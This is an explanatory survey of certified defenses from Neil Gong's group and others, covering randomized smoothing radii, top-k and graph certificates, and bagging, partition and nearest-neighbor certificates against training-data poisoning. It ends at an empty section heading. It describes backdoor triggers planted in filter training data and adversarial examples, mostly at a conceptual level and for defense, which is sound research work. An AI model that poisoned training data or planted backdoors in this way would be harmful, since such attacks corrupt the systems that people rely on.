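# Neil Zhenqiang Gong's certified defenses against adversarial examples and data poisoning

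## What a robustness certificate is

Neil Zhenqiang Gong is a computer security researcher who moved from Iowa State University to Duke University in July 2019. According to the Pratt School of Engineering's *Neil Gong* (2019), he studies how attackers can misuse machine learning and how to protect the learning systems themselves.

Much of that work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from many labeled training examples how to assign labels to inputs. An attacker can alter the input or the training data. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model mislabels it. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) gives the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car no longer recognizes after someone adds a few dots too faint for a person to notice. In data poisoning, the attacker changes,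 adds or deletes training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. For example, an attacker who adds malicious files labeled "harmless" to a malware filter's training data can make the filter let similar files through.

The Pratt School of Engineering's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021) describes a narrower kind of poisoning. The attacker plants training emails that contain a particular line of code and are labeled "safe". The filter then passes any message containing that line, even if it carries malware. This is a backdoor attack, and the planted line is its trigger. Gong said in the same article that his research was "immediately applicable" to malware detection, while stickers on traffic signs were "a more futuristic problem".

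Most early defenses were empirical, meaning that they were supported only by tests against particular attacks. A typical example is defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own confidence scores. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built attacks that beat it 100% of the time, and Cao and Gong got the same result when they ran those attacks. Any empirical defense may fail against an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defense and works around it.

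A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change while the attacker stays within a stated limit. A threat model sets that limit by defining what the attacker may change and by how much. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US government taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary. Certificates usually restrict only the capabilities. In *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), the standard attacker knows the network's architecture and every parameter but can move the input only a bounded distance. For data poisoning, the natural limit is the number of training examples the attacker may change.

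For images, the distance is often the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values from 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of the range each. So a certificate for ℓ2 changes below 0.5 covers faint alterations spread over the picture but gives almost no protection against a sticker, which changes a small patch by a lot.

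### Certified accuracy on ten images

A prediction's certified radius is the size of change to the input below which the prediction provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of a test set that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. For example, certified accuracy at 0.5 is a proven lower limit on the classifier's accuracy on that test set under any attack that changes each input by less than 0.5.

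| Image | Label before the attack | Label after the attack | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1.4 |
| 2 | right | right | 1.1 |
| 3 | right | right | 0.9 |
| 4 | right | right | 0.7 |
| 5 | right | right | 0.6 |
| 6 | right | right | 0.3 |
| 7 | right | right | 0.2 |
| 8 | right | wrong | 0.2 |
| 9 | right | wrong | 0.1 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.8 |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%. Accuracy under this attack is 70%, because the attack flips images 8 and 9. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 50%, from images 1 to 5. The attack failed on images 6 and 7, but no proof rules out a better attack, so accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 50% and 70%. Image 10 has a large radius but does not count toward certified accuracy, because its label is wrong and a certificate proves only that the label is stable. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy falls to 20%.

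*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that robustness measured under fixed attacks exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the size of the gap to conservative certificates computed from only 200 random samples. That may be right, but two other factors would also widen the gap. The attacks were fairly weak, since they were built against a different model and then transferred, and the attack figures count only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

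### Randomized smoothing

The certificates of Cohen and colleagues, and several from Gong's group, are based on randomized smoothing. This method uses a base classifier, which can be any ordinary classifier, and a noise level σ. To classify a photograph, the defender makes many noisy copies of it, adding to each pixel value in each copy a new random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The defender then runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the most common label. If the base classifier labels 900 of 1,000 copies "stop sign" and 60 "yield sign", the answer is "stop sign".

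The vote helps because the noise is much larger than the alterations it guards against. A slight change to the photograph shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new sets of possible copies mostly overlap. If a label wins a strong majority of the base classifier's votes on the old set, it cannot lose that majority on the new one unless the shift is large enough. Because the base classifier must classify noisy images, defenders normally train it on them as well.

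Cao and Gong proposed an early version in 2017, called region-based classification. They sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube (a box in many dimensions) around each adversarial example made from a handwritten 0. In most cases, the network labeled most of the points 0. The adversarial examples were just inside regions that the network labels incorrectly. So their defense samples 1,000 points uniformly from a hypercube around the input and takes a majority vote of the network's labels for them. They chose the largest hypercube that did not reduce accuracy on a separate set of unaltered images.

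Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and at 90.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's standard attacks, when aimed at a chosen wrong label, fell from 100% to under 20% on MNIST and under 7% on CIFAR-10. A stronger, high-confidence version still succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets, though it needed 70% more noise on MNIST and twice as much on CIFAR-10. Pushing each adversarial example further in the direction it had already moved succeeded up to 64% of the time on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10. All these attacks were built against the base classifier, because the vote gave the attack algorithms no gradient to follow. An attack optimized against the vote could have succeeded more often, and the paper proved no limit on how much more often.

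In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, a 2019 paper from Gong's own group, Jia, Cao and colleagues call the 2017 paper the first to propose randomized smoothing as an empirical defense. Cohen and colleagues, who are outside the group, also list it among the earlier methods that had no proven guarantee.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record can shift the distribution of outputs only by a bounded amount. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. In the simplest case, with Laplace noise, an attack within the limit can lower a label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε and raise another's by at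 most the same factor, where a smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. Such an attack therefore cannot change the prediction if the top label's average score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, or about 2.7 times when ε = 0.5.

This made certificates feasible on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier methods had to analyze a network's internals and could not handle a network large enough for ImageNet. The radii were small. Lecuyer and colleagues reached 60% certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1, but ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius, but the smoothed classifier was still always more robust than either proof could show.

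### The radius and the worst base classifier

Cohen and colleagues closed that gap in 2019. Their theorem states that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here R is the certified radius and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. pA is a lower bound on the chance that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the unaltered input the top label, and pB is an upper bound on the chance that it gives such a copy any one other label. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the corresponding z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

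When σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 if pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. It rises to 1.16 if they are 0.99 and 0.01, and falls to 0.13 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. More noise would enlarge the radius if pA and pB stayed the same. But it also makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers pA.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except these probabilities, so it must hold for every base classifier that fits them. It does this by finding the worst one, which gives the top label to at least pA of the noisy copies of the original input but to as small a share as possible of the noisy copies of the attacker's shifted input.

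Each point in the space has one density under the original cloud and another under the shifted one. The opponent should assign the top label to points in order, starting where the shifted density is lowest relative to the original, until the quota pA is full. This greedy rule comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from statistics about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of shifted to original density rises steadily in the direction of the shift. The worst base classifier therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift and gives the top label to everything on the side the attacker is moving away from.

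Under this worst case, a shift of length d leaves the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). A rival label's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ), by the same argument in reverse. Setting the two probabilities equal and solving for d gives R. In the example with pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 cuts the top label's guaranteed probability from 90% to about 61%. The label keeps a guaranteed majority until the shift reaches 0.64.

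The certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can enlarge it without further assumptions about the base classifier: for any longer shift, the opponent's classifier fits the known probabilities and changes its label. A real network need not be anywhere near that bad. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version never changes its label at all, yet whose certified radius is as close to zero as one likes. (Jia and colleagues later extended the theorem from the single top label to the top k labels, with this formula as the case k = 1.)

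### Sampling and confidence

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label came up. From that count they computed a lower bound on pA with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for repeated yes-or-no trials. They set pB to one minus this lower bound, which is safe because no other label can have a probability larger than the remainder. If the lower bound on pA was one half or less, the procedure abstained.

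The bound is chosen to fail at most once in 1,000 times, so the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The uncertainty comes only from the defender's random draws of noise, and a cleverer attacker cannot exploit it. The failure rate applies to each image separately, so certifying 10,000 images at this level could produce up to about ten invalid certificates on average.

The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. At 99.9% confidence, 100 copies that all get the same label support a radius of about 1.5σ, and 100,000 support about 3.8σ. On the hardware of the time, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the vote can be too close to settle on a label. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote near a tie and make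 the system abstain, which the theorem does not prevent.

On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0, certified accuracy was 12% and ordinary accuracy was 44%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster and, on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy above 75% at radius 3.0. That radius is in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so the result can't be compared with Cohen and colleagues' figures. The method also uses a locally linearized version of the network, so its certificates presumably depend on how well that approximation fits, while the 2019 theorem does not require one.

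## Certificates from added noise: top-k predictions and graphs

Cohen and colleagues' certificate protects only the label that wins the vote, but many systems return several answers. A search engine returns a page of results, and an image-tagging service attaches a few tags to each photograph. Users of these systems mostly care whether the right answer is on the list, so the useful guarantee is that an attacker can't push it off. Jia and colleagues proved the first such guarantee, for a smoothed classifier that returns the k labels with the largest label probabilities. A label's probability is the chance that the base classifier gives that label to a noisy copy of the input.

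### Why a list needs its own proof

A label that provably stays in first place also stays in the top k, so the top-1 radius is a safe radius for the top k too. But it is smaller than it needs to be. To push a label out of the top three, an attacker has to raise three other labels above it at once, and those three have to share the available probability. A label that starts in second place has no top-1 radius, but it may still be secure in the top k.

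The theorem covers ℓ2 changes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the label to protect. Take the k rivals with the largest upper bounds, and let s_t be the sum of the t smallest of those k bounds. The label stays in the top k for every change shorter than R, where R solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of [ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ) / t ]

The left side is the lowest probability that the label can have after a shift of length R, as in the top-1 proof. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the weakest of the k rivals, which matters because the label drops out of the top k only if all k rivals overtake it. By the Neyman-Pearson argument, the combined probability of any group of t rivals can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ). The weakest member's probability can't exceed the group's average, so this bound is divided by t.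 Every group size gives a valid upper bound, so the proof takes the minimum over t.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies "stop sign", 10% "yield", 6% "speed limit" and 4% "no entry". The top-1 radius is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.282), or about 0.53. For the top three, each group size gives its own radius:

| t | Rivals in the group | Combined probability | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
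| 1 | no entry | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 2 | no entry, speed limit | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 3 | all three | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The label is safe while its probability is above any one of the ceilings, so the largest radius is the one that applies. At a shift of 0.76, the guaranteed probability of "stop sign" has fallen from 80% to 25%. The three rivals then have at most 75% between them, so they can't all be above 25%. At shifts between 0.53 and 0.76, an attacker might put "yield" first, but "stop sign" stays on the list.

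By the same reasoning, a label can make the list without a majority. Any label with more than a quarter of the votes must be in the top three, and any label with more than a sixth must be in the top five.

Jia and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. The hard part of the paper is constructing the worst-case base classifier, because all k rivals must overtake the label at the same shift. The proof divides the space into k separate regions and shows that each one gains enough probability. The proof assumes that the label's lower bound and the k rivals' upper bounds add up to no more than 1. True probabilities always satisfy this, but bounds estimated from samples may not, so a radius computed in practice may be somewhat smaller than the best possible one.

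### Estimating the radius

The paper gives two methods for estimating the probabilities from the votes. BinoCP, which follows Cohen and colleagues, computes only the lower bound p and assumes that any single rival could have all the remaining probability, 1 − p. SimuEM computes a separate upper bound for every rival. Because all the bounds must hold at once, SimuEM divides the permitted failure rate of 0.1% by the number of labels. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so each bound may fail at most once in a million times, which makes it a little looser.

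Sampling error aside, BinoCP would cut the top-1 radius in the stop-sign example from 0.53 to 0.42, because it treats the 10% rival as if it had 20%. The top-3 radius would stay at 0.76, since it depends only on the rivals' total. In the experiments on the top three labels, SimuEM certified more images at small radii and BinoCP certified more at large ones. A large radius requires p to be close to 1, and 1 − p is then a good bound on any rival.

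The equation generally has no closed-form solution when k is above 1, so the algorithm finds R by binary search. For each t, the label's lead over the ceiling shrinks steadily as R grows, so it reaches zero at exactly one value of R. The algorithm halves an interval around that value until it is narrower than 0.00001, then returns the lower end, where the label is still safe. The search can therefore make the result slightly too small but never too large. The certified radius is the largest result over all t.

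### Results on images

Jia and colleagues applied this to the networks that Cohen and colleagues had already trained, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.5. A test image counts toward certified top-k accuracy if its true label provably stays in the top k. These are the figures at a radius of 0.5:

| Dataset | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |
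| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |

The ImageNet gain means more than the CIFAR-10 gain because five labels drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 would include the right one 0.5% of the time, compared with 30% for three drawn from CIFAR-10's ten.

A change of 0.5 is tiny when spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 pixel values at the usual input size. Each value moves by about 0.13% of its range, or a third of one step on a 256-level scale. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so the same change moves each by about two steps. With a smaller σ, the classifiers were more accurate on unaltered images, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the radius grew.

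Later work has raised certified accuracy mainly by improving the base classifier. The leading approach uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate still holds because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 41.0% with plain Gaussian smoothing and 55.4% with a diffusion model, but testing with the diffusion model took 95 hours instead of two.

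On ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) pairs a diffusion model with a classifier that labels 88.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report the best certified accuracy on ImageNet to that date. They noticed that the diffusion model misjudges the noise, so the cleaned pictures differ from those the classifier learned from. They trained the classifier on the worst such cases. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion methods still lead on ImageNet, though the paper's own method runs 9 to 12 times faster. So 46.6% is no longer a fair measure of what smoothing can certify at a radius of 0.5.

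*LipNeXt* (2026) rejects smoothing for security-critical uses because smoothing's certificates can be wrong and each image needs thousands of runs of the network. It proposes networks whose guarantees involve no random sampling. The amount of computation seems the stronger objection, since a certificate failure rate of 0.1% is small next to the share of images that smoothed classifiers get wrong.

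### Flipping edges instead of adding Gaussian noise

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships or papers joined by citations. A graph neural network labels a node, or a whole graph, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbors. An attacker who controls some accounts in a social network can add or delete friendships to change the predicted label.

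Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, perturb a graph by randomly adding and deleting edges. Gaussian noise is unsuitable here because two nodes are either joined (1) or not (0), and a value of 0.7 has no meaning. Each pair of nodes keeps its status with probability β and switches with probability 1 − β. The vote then works as it does for images. The certificate is a whole number K such that the label stays the same if the attacker adds or deletes at most K edges, in any combination.

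The Neyman-Pearson argument also works here, with counting instead of geometry. If the attacker changes k pairs, whether a noisy graph is more likely to come from the original or the attacked graph depends only on how many of those k pairs are the same in it as in the original. The worst base classifier gives the top label first to noisy graphs where all k pairs match, then to those where all but one match, and so on until the probabilities of these graphs add up to the label's known probability.

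For example, suppose β is 0.7 and the top label wins 95% of the votes. Its guaranteed share falls to 88% after one changed edge, 73% after two, 60% after three, 53% after four and 43% after five, so the certified size is four edges. Certifying 15 edges at this noise level requires about 99.94% of the votes. Even if every vote agrees, 10,000 noisy graphs are too few to establish that share at 99.9% confidence. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 for their 15-edge results.

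The theorem applies to any base classifier with yes-or-no inputs, and Wang and colleagues proved that K is tight. Smoothing such data was not a new idea. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues credit Guang-He Lee and colleagues with tight certificates for discrete data in 2019.

### What the graph certificates achieved

Wang and colleagues tested node classification on three citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and whole-graph classification on datasets of chemical compounds (MUTAG), proteins (PROTEINS) and film collaborations (IMDB). On Cora, which has 2,708 documents in seven classes, certified accuracy was 55% against 5 changed edges, 50% against 10 and 49% against 15. The average document in Cora has about four edges, so 15 changes are more than enough to replace all of them.

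This result is limited to 100 test nodes and to an attacker who can change only the target node's own links. The theorem would also cover an attacker who can change the link between any two nodes, but the defender would then have to randomly flip links across all pairs. At β = 0.7, that would add about 1.1 million false edges to Cora's 5,429 real ones.

On MUTAG, certified accuracy was 45% against 5 or 10 changed edges and 40% against 15. MUTAG has only two classes, so a classifier that always gave the more common label would be correct about half the time or more, however the edges were changed. The certificates are therefore valid but of little practical use.

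A similar comparison matters for Cora, because a graph certificate is useful only if the certified classifier beats one that ignores the edges. Wang and colleagues found that at β = 0.5 certified accuracy did not fall as the attack grew, because the noisy graphs were completely random and the classifier could rely only on the node features, here the words in each document.

The group had first used this kind of noise for community detection, which divides a graph into densely connected communities. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers attackers who change edges to split a community or merge separate ones. The defender picks a set of nodes, runs any detection method on many noisy graphs and takes a majority vote on whether the nodes belong together. The certificate gives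 the number of edge changes that can't reverse the answer, and it is also tight. The experiments used the Louvain method on email, co-authorship and Amazon product graphs. Each vote covers only one set of nodes, so the answers for different sets may not be consistent with a single division of the graph.

### The accuracy cost and attempts to reduce it

Random flips damage a graph badly because most pairs of nodes are not joined, so most flips add false edges. Lai and colleagues measured the damage with a related method, SparseSmooth, which adds and deletes edges at separate rates. Their version of Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges. Deleting 60% of the edges and adding 20% of the missing ones leaves about 1,500 real edges among some 444,000 false ones. Ordinary accuracy fell to 14.7%, no better than guessing among six classes.

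The main remedy, SimAug, removes noise from graphs, as diffusion models do from images. It learns from the features of connected nodes which pairs are likely to have an edge, then deletes unlikely edges from each noisy graph and restores likely ones before the base classifier is applied. On Citeseer, with the same noise, ordinary accuracy rose from 14.7% to 70.9%, and certified accuracy against 20 added edges rose by the same amount.

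That 70.9% did not fall between zero and 20 added edges. SimAug rebuilds the graph from node features, so the classifier probably makes little use of the original edges, much as at β = 0.5. The certificate does not cover an attacker who can edit the features. The gains were smaller but perhaps more informative when the noise only deleted edges. Ordinary accuracy on Citeseer rose from 70.0% to 73.8%, and certified accuracy against 20 deletions rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

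*AuditVotes* also discards the base classifier's low-confidence votes, and its highest figures depend on this filter. The proof for the filter appears to be wrong, because it treats a label's share of the remaining votes as its share of all the noisy copies. If the filter discards most copies, a label can have nearly all the remaining votes but only a small share of all the copies. A modest attack could then add many confident votes for another label. The SimAug figures above do not use the filter.

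Scholten and colleagues reduce the damage another way, by adding noise to only a random subset of nodes or pixels. This suits defending against attackers who control a few accounts but can change those completely. The graph certificates cover node features, though Scholten and colleagues say the method could in principle extend to edges.

GNNCert, which Binghui Wang, Jinyuan Jia and two coauthors published in 2024, uses voting instead of added noise. It sorts the edges into fixed groups, labels the node once from each group and takes a majority vote, so one changed edge can affect only one vote. In Lai and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, another citation graph, GNNCert with 20 groups had an ordinary accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 65.1% against seven changed edges. SparseSmooth, with noise that only deleted edges, had a higher ordinary accuracy, 78.1%, but a lower certified accuracy,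 59.6%, against seven deletions. Against ten, SparseSmooth's certified accuracy was 54.9%, while GNNCert's fell to 5.7% because ten changed votes out of 20 can overturn almost any majority.

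## Certificates from voting: bagging, nearest neighbors and point clouds

GNNCert's way of counting votes also works against data poisoning. Suppose a defender trains many base classifiers, each on a small part of the training data, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned training example can affect only the classifiers that trained on it. At worst, each of those switches from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two votes. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the lead is more than twice the number of classifiers the attacker can affect. The defender doesn't need to know how poisoning changes a neural network, because the proof assumes the attacker controls the vote of every affected classifier.

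### Bagging

Bagging is a standard technique that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 to make classifiers more accurate. It draws many random subsamples of the training set, trains a base classifier on each and returns the label they predict most often. Battista Biggio and colleagues proposed it as an empirical defense against poisoning in 2011. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging with any learning algorithm has a certificate against poisoning.

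Each subsample has k examples, drawn with replacement from the n in the training set. A label's probability is now the chance that a classifier trained on a random subsample gives that label. Let Δ be the top label's lead over the runner-up in probability. If an attacker modifies r training examples, a random subsample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. The attacker can influence only the remaining subsamples, and at worst all of them move from the top label to the runner-up. So the label is safe while twice their share is less than Δ. Solving for r gives the certified poisoning size, the number of poisoned examples up to which the prediction provably stays the same:

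r* = ⌈n × (1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/k)) − 1⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and the formula omits two negligible rounding terms. Jia and colleagues give similar formulas for attackers who only insert or only delete examples. With 60,000 training examples and a lead of 0.85, the certified sizes are:

| Attack | Subsamples of 30 | Subsamples of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Modify examples | 1,096 | 331 |
| Insert examples | 1,243 | 370 |
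| Delete examples | 3,676 | 1,127 |

Deletion is the easiest attack to withstand because every subsample drawn afterwards still contains only clean examples. An attacker who combines deletion, insertion and modification does no better than one who only modifies examples, since modifying an example is equivalent to deleting it and inserting another.

Small subsamples look better in the table only because both columns use the same lead. Networks trained on 30 handwritten digits make more mistakes than networks trained on 100, so their votes are more divided and the lead shrinks. In the experiments, larger subsamples gave higher accuracy without an attack, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

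The certificate is tight, but the worst-case learning algorithm used to show this is so fragile that one poisoned example in a subsample is enough to change its classifier's prediction.

On MNIST, certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples, or one in every 600, with 1,000 base classifiers and subsamples of 100. Because the same 1,000 classifiers vote on all 10,000 test images, Jia and colleagues used SimuEM with a permitted failure rate of 0.1% for the whole test set, whereas Cohen and colleagues had allowed 0.1% for each image. Because of this stricter limit, the certified size with subsamples of 100 is only about 390 modified examples, even if all 1,000 classifiers agree.

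The paper also compares bagging with earlier certified defenses on a smaller task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart with 13,007 training images. Against 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the earlier methods had 0%. One of them relied on differential privacy. The others, including a 2020 method from Gong's group, randomly flipped pixel values and labels in the training set. The flipping methods certify a number of changed values, and each image has 784 pixels and a label, so withstanding 50 poisoned images means certifying 39,250 changes. The 0% shows that flipping values is poorly suited to stopping an attacker who can replace whole examples, but it is little evidence of how well those methods handle the weaker attacks they address.

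### Fixed partitions

At about the same time, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed dividing the training set into non-overlapping parts and training a base classifier on each. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, assigns each example to a part. Inserting or deleting an example affects one base classifier, while modifying an example can affect two, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The certificate involves no sampling, so it has no failure rate, but training must be deterministic. At least half of the test images had certificates against more than 500 insertions on MNIST and against nine on CIFAR-10.

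With the same lead, bagging can certify robustness to more modified examples than partitioning the training set can. If 60,000 examples are split into 600 parts, each classifier trains on about 100. A lead of 0.85 is then 510 votes, enough to withstand about 127 modified examples, compared with 331 for bagging. One reason is that modifying one example can change two parts. Another is that the attacker can send each poisoned example to a different part, while in bagging several often land in the same random subsample and so affect only one classifier.

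With either method, the number of poisoned examples that a prediction can withstand is roughly proportional to the size of the training set divided by the number of examples per classifier. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a correct prediction needs at least m clean examples, no defense trained on n examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/m poisoned ones. Partitioning would then be optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the base learner needs as few examples as possible.

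A constant factor can still make a large difference. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, call partitioning the current state of the art against general poisoning, but object to the assumption that one bad label can always change a base classifier's vote. They calculate how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each part to change that vote. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts without it. This does not conflict with tightness, because the calculation uses knowledge of the learner. But the method covers only changed labels, and the main results are for idealized, infinitely wide networks.

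### Nearest neighbors

Some simple classifiers already work by voting. The k-nearest-neighbors method finds the k training examples closest to the input and returns their most common label. Radius nearest neighbors does the same with every training example within a fixed distance of the input. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that each voter in both methods is a single training example, so one poisoned example corrupts only one vote.

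With k nearest neighbors, an attacker who inserts an example close to the input pushes out the most distant neighbor. The top label may lose a vote and the runner-up may gain one. Deleting a neighbor lets the next-closest example in, with the same result at worst. A modification also replaces at most one voter. So if the top label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, each poisoned example reduces the lead by at most two, and the certified poisoning size is

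⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

where t is 1 if the top label would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Suppose 3,500 of 5,000 neighbors vote for the top label and 900 for the runner-up. After 1,299 poisoned examples the count is at worst 2,201 to 2,199. One more makes it 2,200 each, so the certified size is 1,299 or 1,300, depending on the tie-break. The proof needs no random sampling, but ties must follow a fixed order, both between labels and between training examples at the same distance.

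### One attack on many predictions

The certificates so far assume the attacker can poison the training set separately for each test image. In reality, one poisoned training set has to cause all the errors. Poison that changes the prediction for one image may not change another, so adding up separate certificates understates the accuracy that remains under attack.

Jia and colleagues used this to prove a better bound for radius nearest neighbors. They group test images that have different predicted labels. Deleting a training image of a 3 can take a vote from the image predicted to be a 3, but not from those predicted to be a 5 or an 8, so the attacker has to divide the deletions among the images in the group. The proof counts every inserted example against every image in the group, which favors the attacker.

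Suppose three correctly classified images have leads of 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 votes, and an attacker can modify 1,000 training examples. Each image is vulnerable on its own, because 1,000 modifications can reduce a lead by 2,000. The 1,000 insertions reduce all three leads, to 500, 600 and 700. The attacker then needs 500 deletions for the first image and 600 for the second, which is more than the 1,000 available, so at most one prediction can change. Separate certificates therefore give this group a certified accuracy of zero, while the joint certificate gives two thirds. The argument fails for k nearest neighbors, because an inserted example also pushes out an old neighbor, so it can take votes from several labels at once.

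On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, joint certification raised the certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbors by 15.1 percentage points, to 22.9 points above bagging and 40.8 above partitioning. The paper's text doesn't give the certified accuracies, but they follow from these differences and the experiment's settings. Partitioning used 2,500 parts, and 1,000 modified examples can affect 2,000 of them, more than enough to overturn a unanimous vote. Partitioning's certified accuracy was therefore zero, which puts radius nearest neighbors at 40.8% and bagging at 17.9%. Even with radius nearest neighbors, most of the test images had no guarantee.

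For this comparison, Jia and colleagues tuned all the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack. They plot that accuracy but don't give its value. Using 5,000 neighbors, the default for k, probably lowers that accuracy, because MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. Fewer neighbors made the classifier more accurate without an attack but less robust.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, extended the idea to bagging. They search for the attack that changes the most predictions at once, an integer programming problem that is too hard to solve exactly for a large test set. Splitting the test set into smaller groups makes the problem manageable and still gives a valid bound. They also replaced bagging's random subsamples with hash-based ones, so that each training example can affect only a limited number of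 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with 50 classifiers and ten inserted or deleted examples, certifying images in groups rather than separately raised certified accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%.

Chen and colleagues rank the certificate from Gong's group last of three for ordinary bagging, but their results support this only for small attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it had a certified accuracy of 52.0% when the attack budget was 20% of the number of classifiers, while their two certificates had zero. This is probably because they assume an attacker who knows which subsamples the defender drew and can poison the examples that appear in most of them, whereas the Gong group's certificate covers random draws that the attacker can't predict. Hash-based bagging did better than all three, with 82.5% before any grouping.

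Voting certificates have since spread beyond images to graphs and language generation. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) partitions graph data in which some objects are known to be clean. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats each word or word fragment a language model generates as a classification, and adapts both partitioning and collective certificates to this setting.

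### Clean features and a fixed trigger

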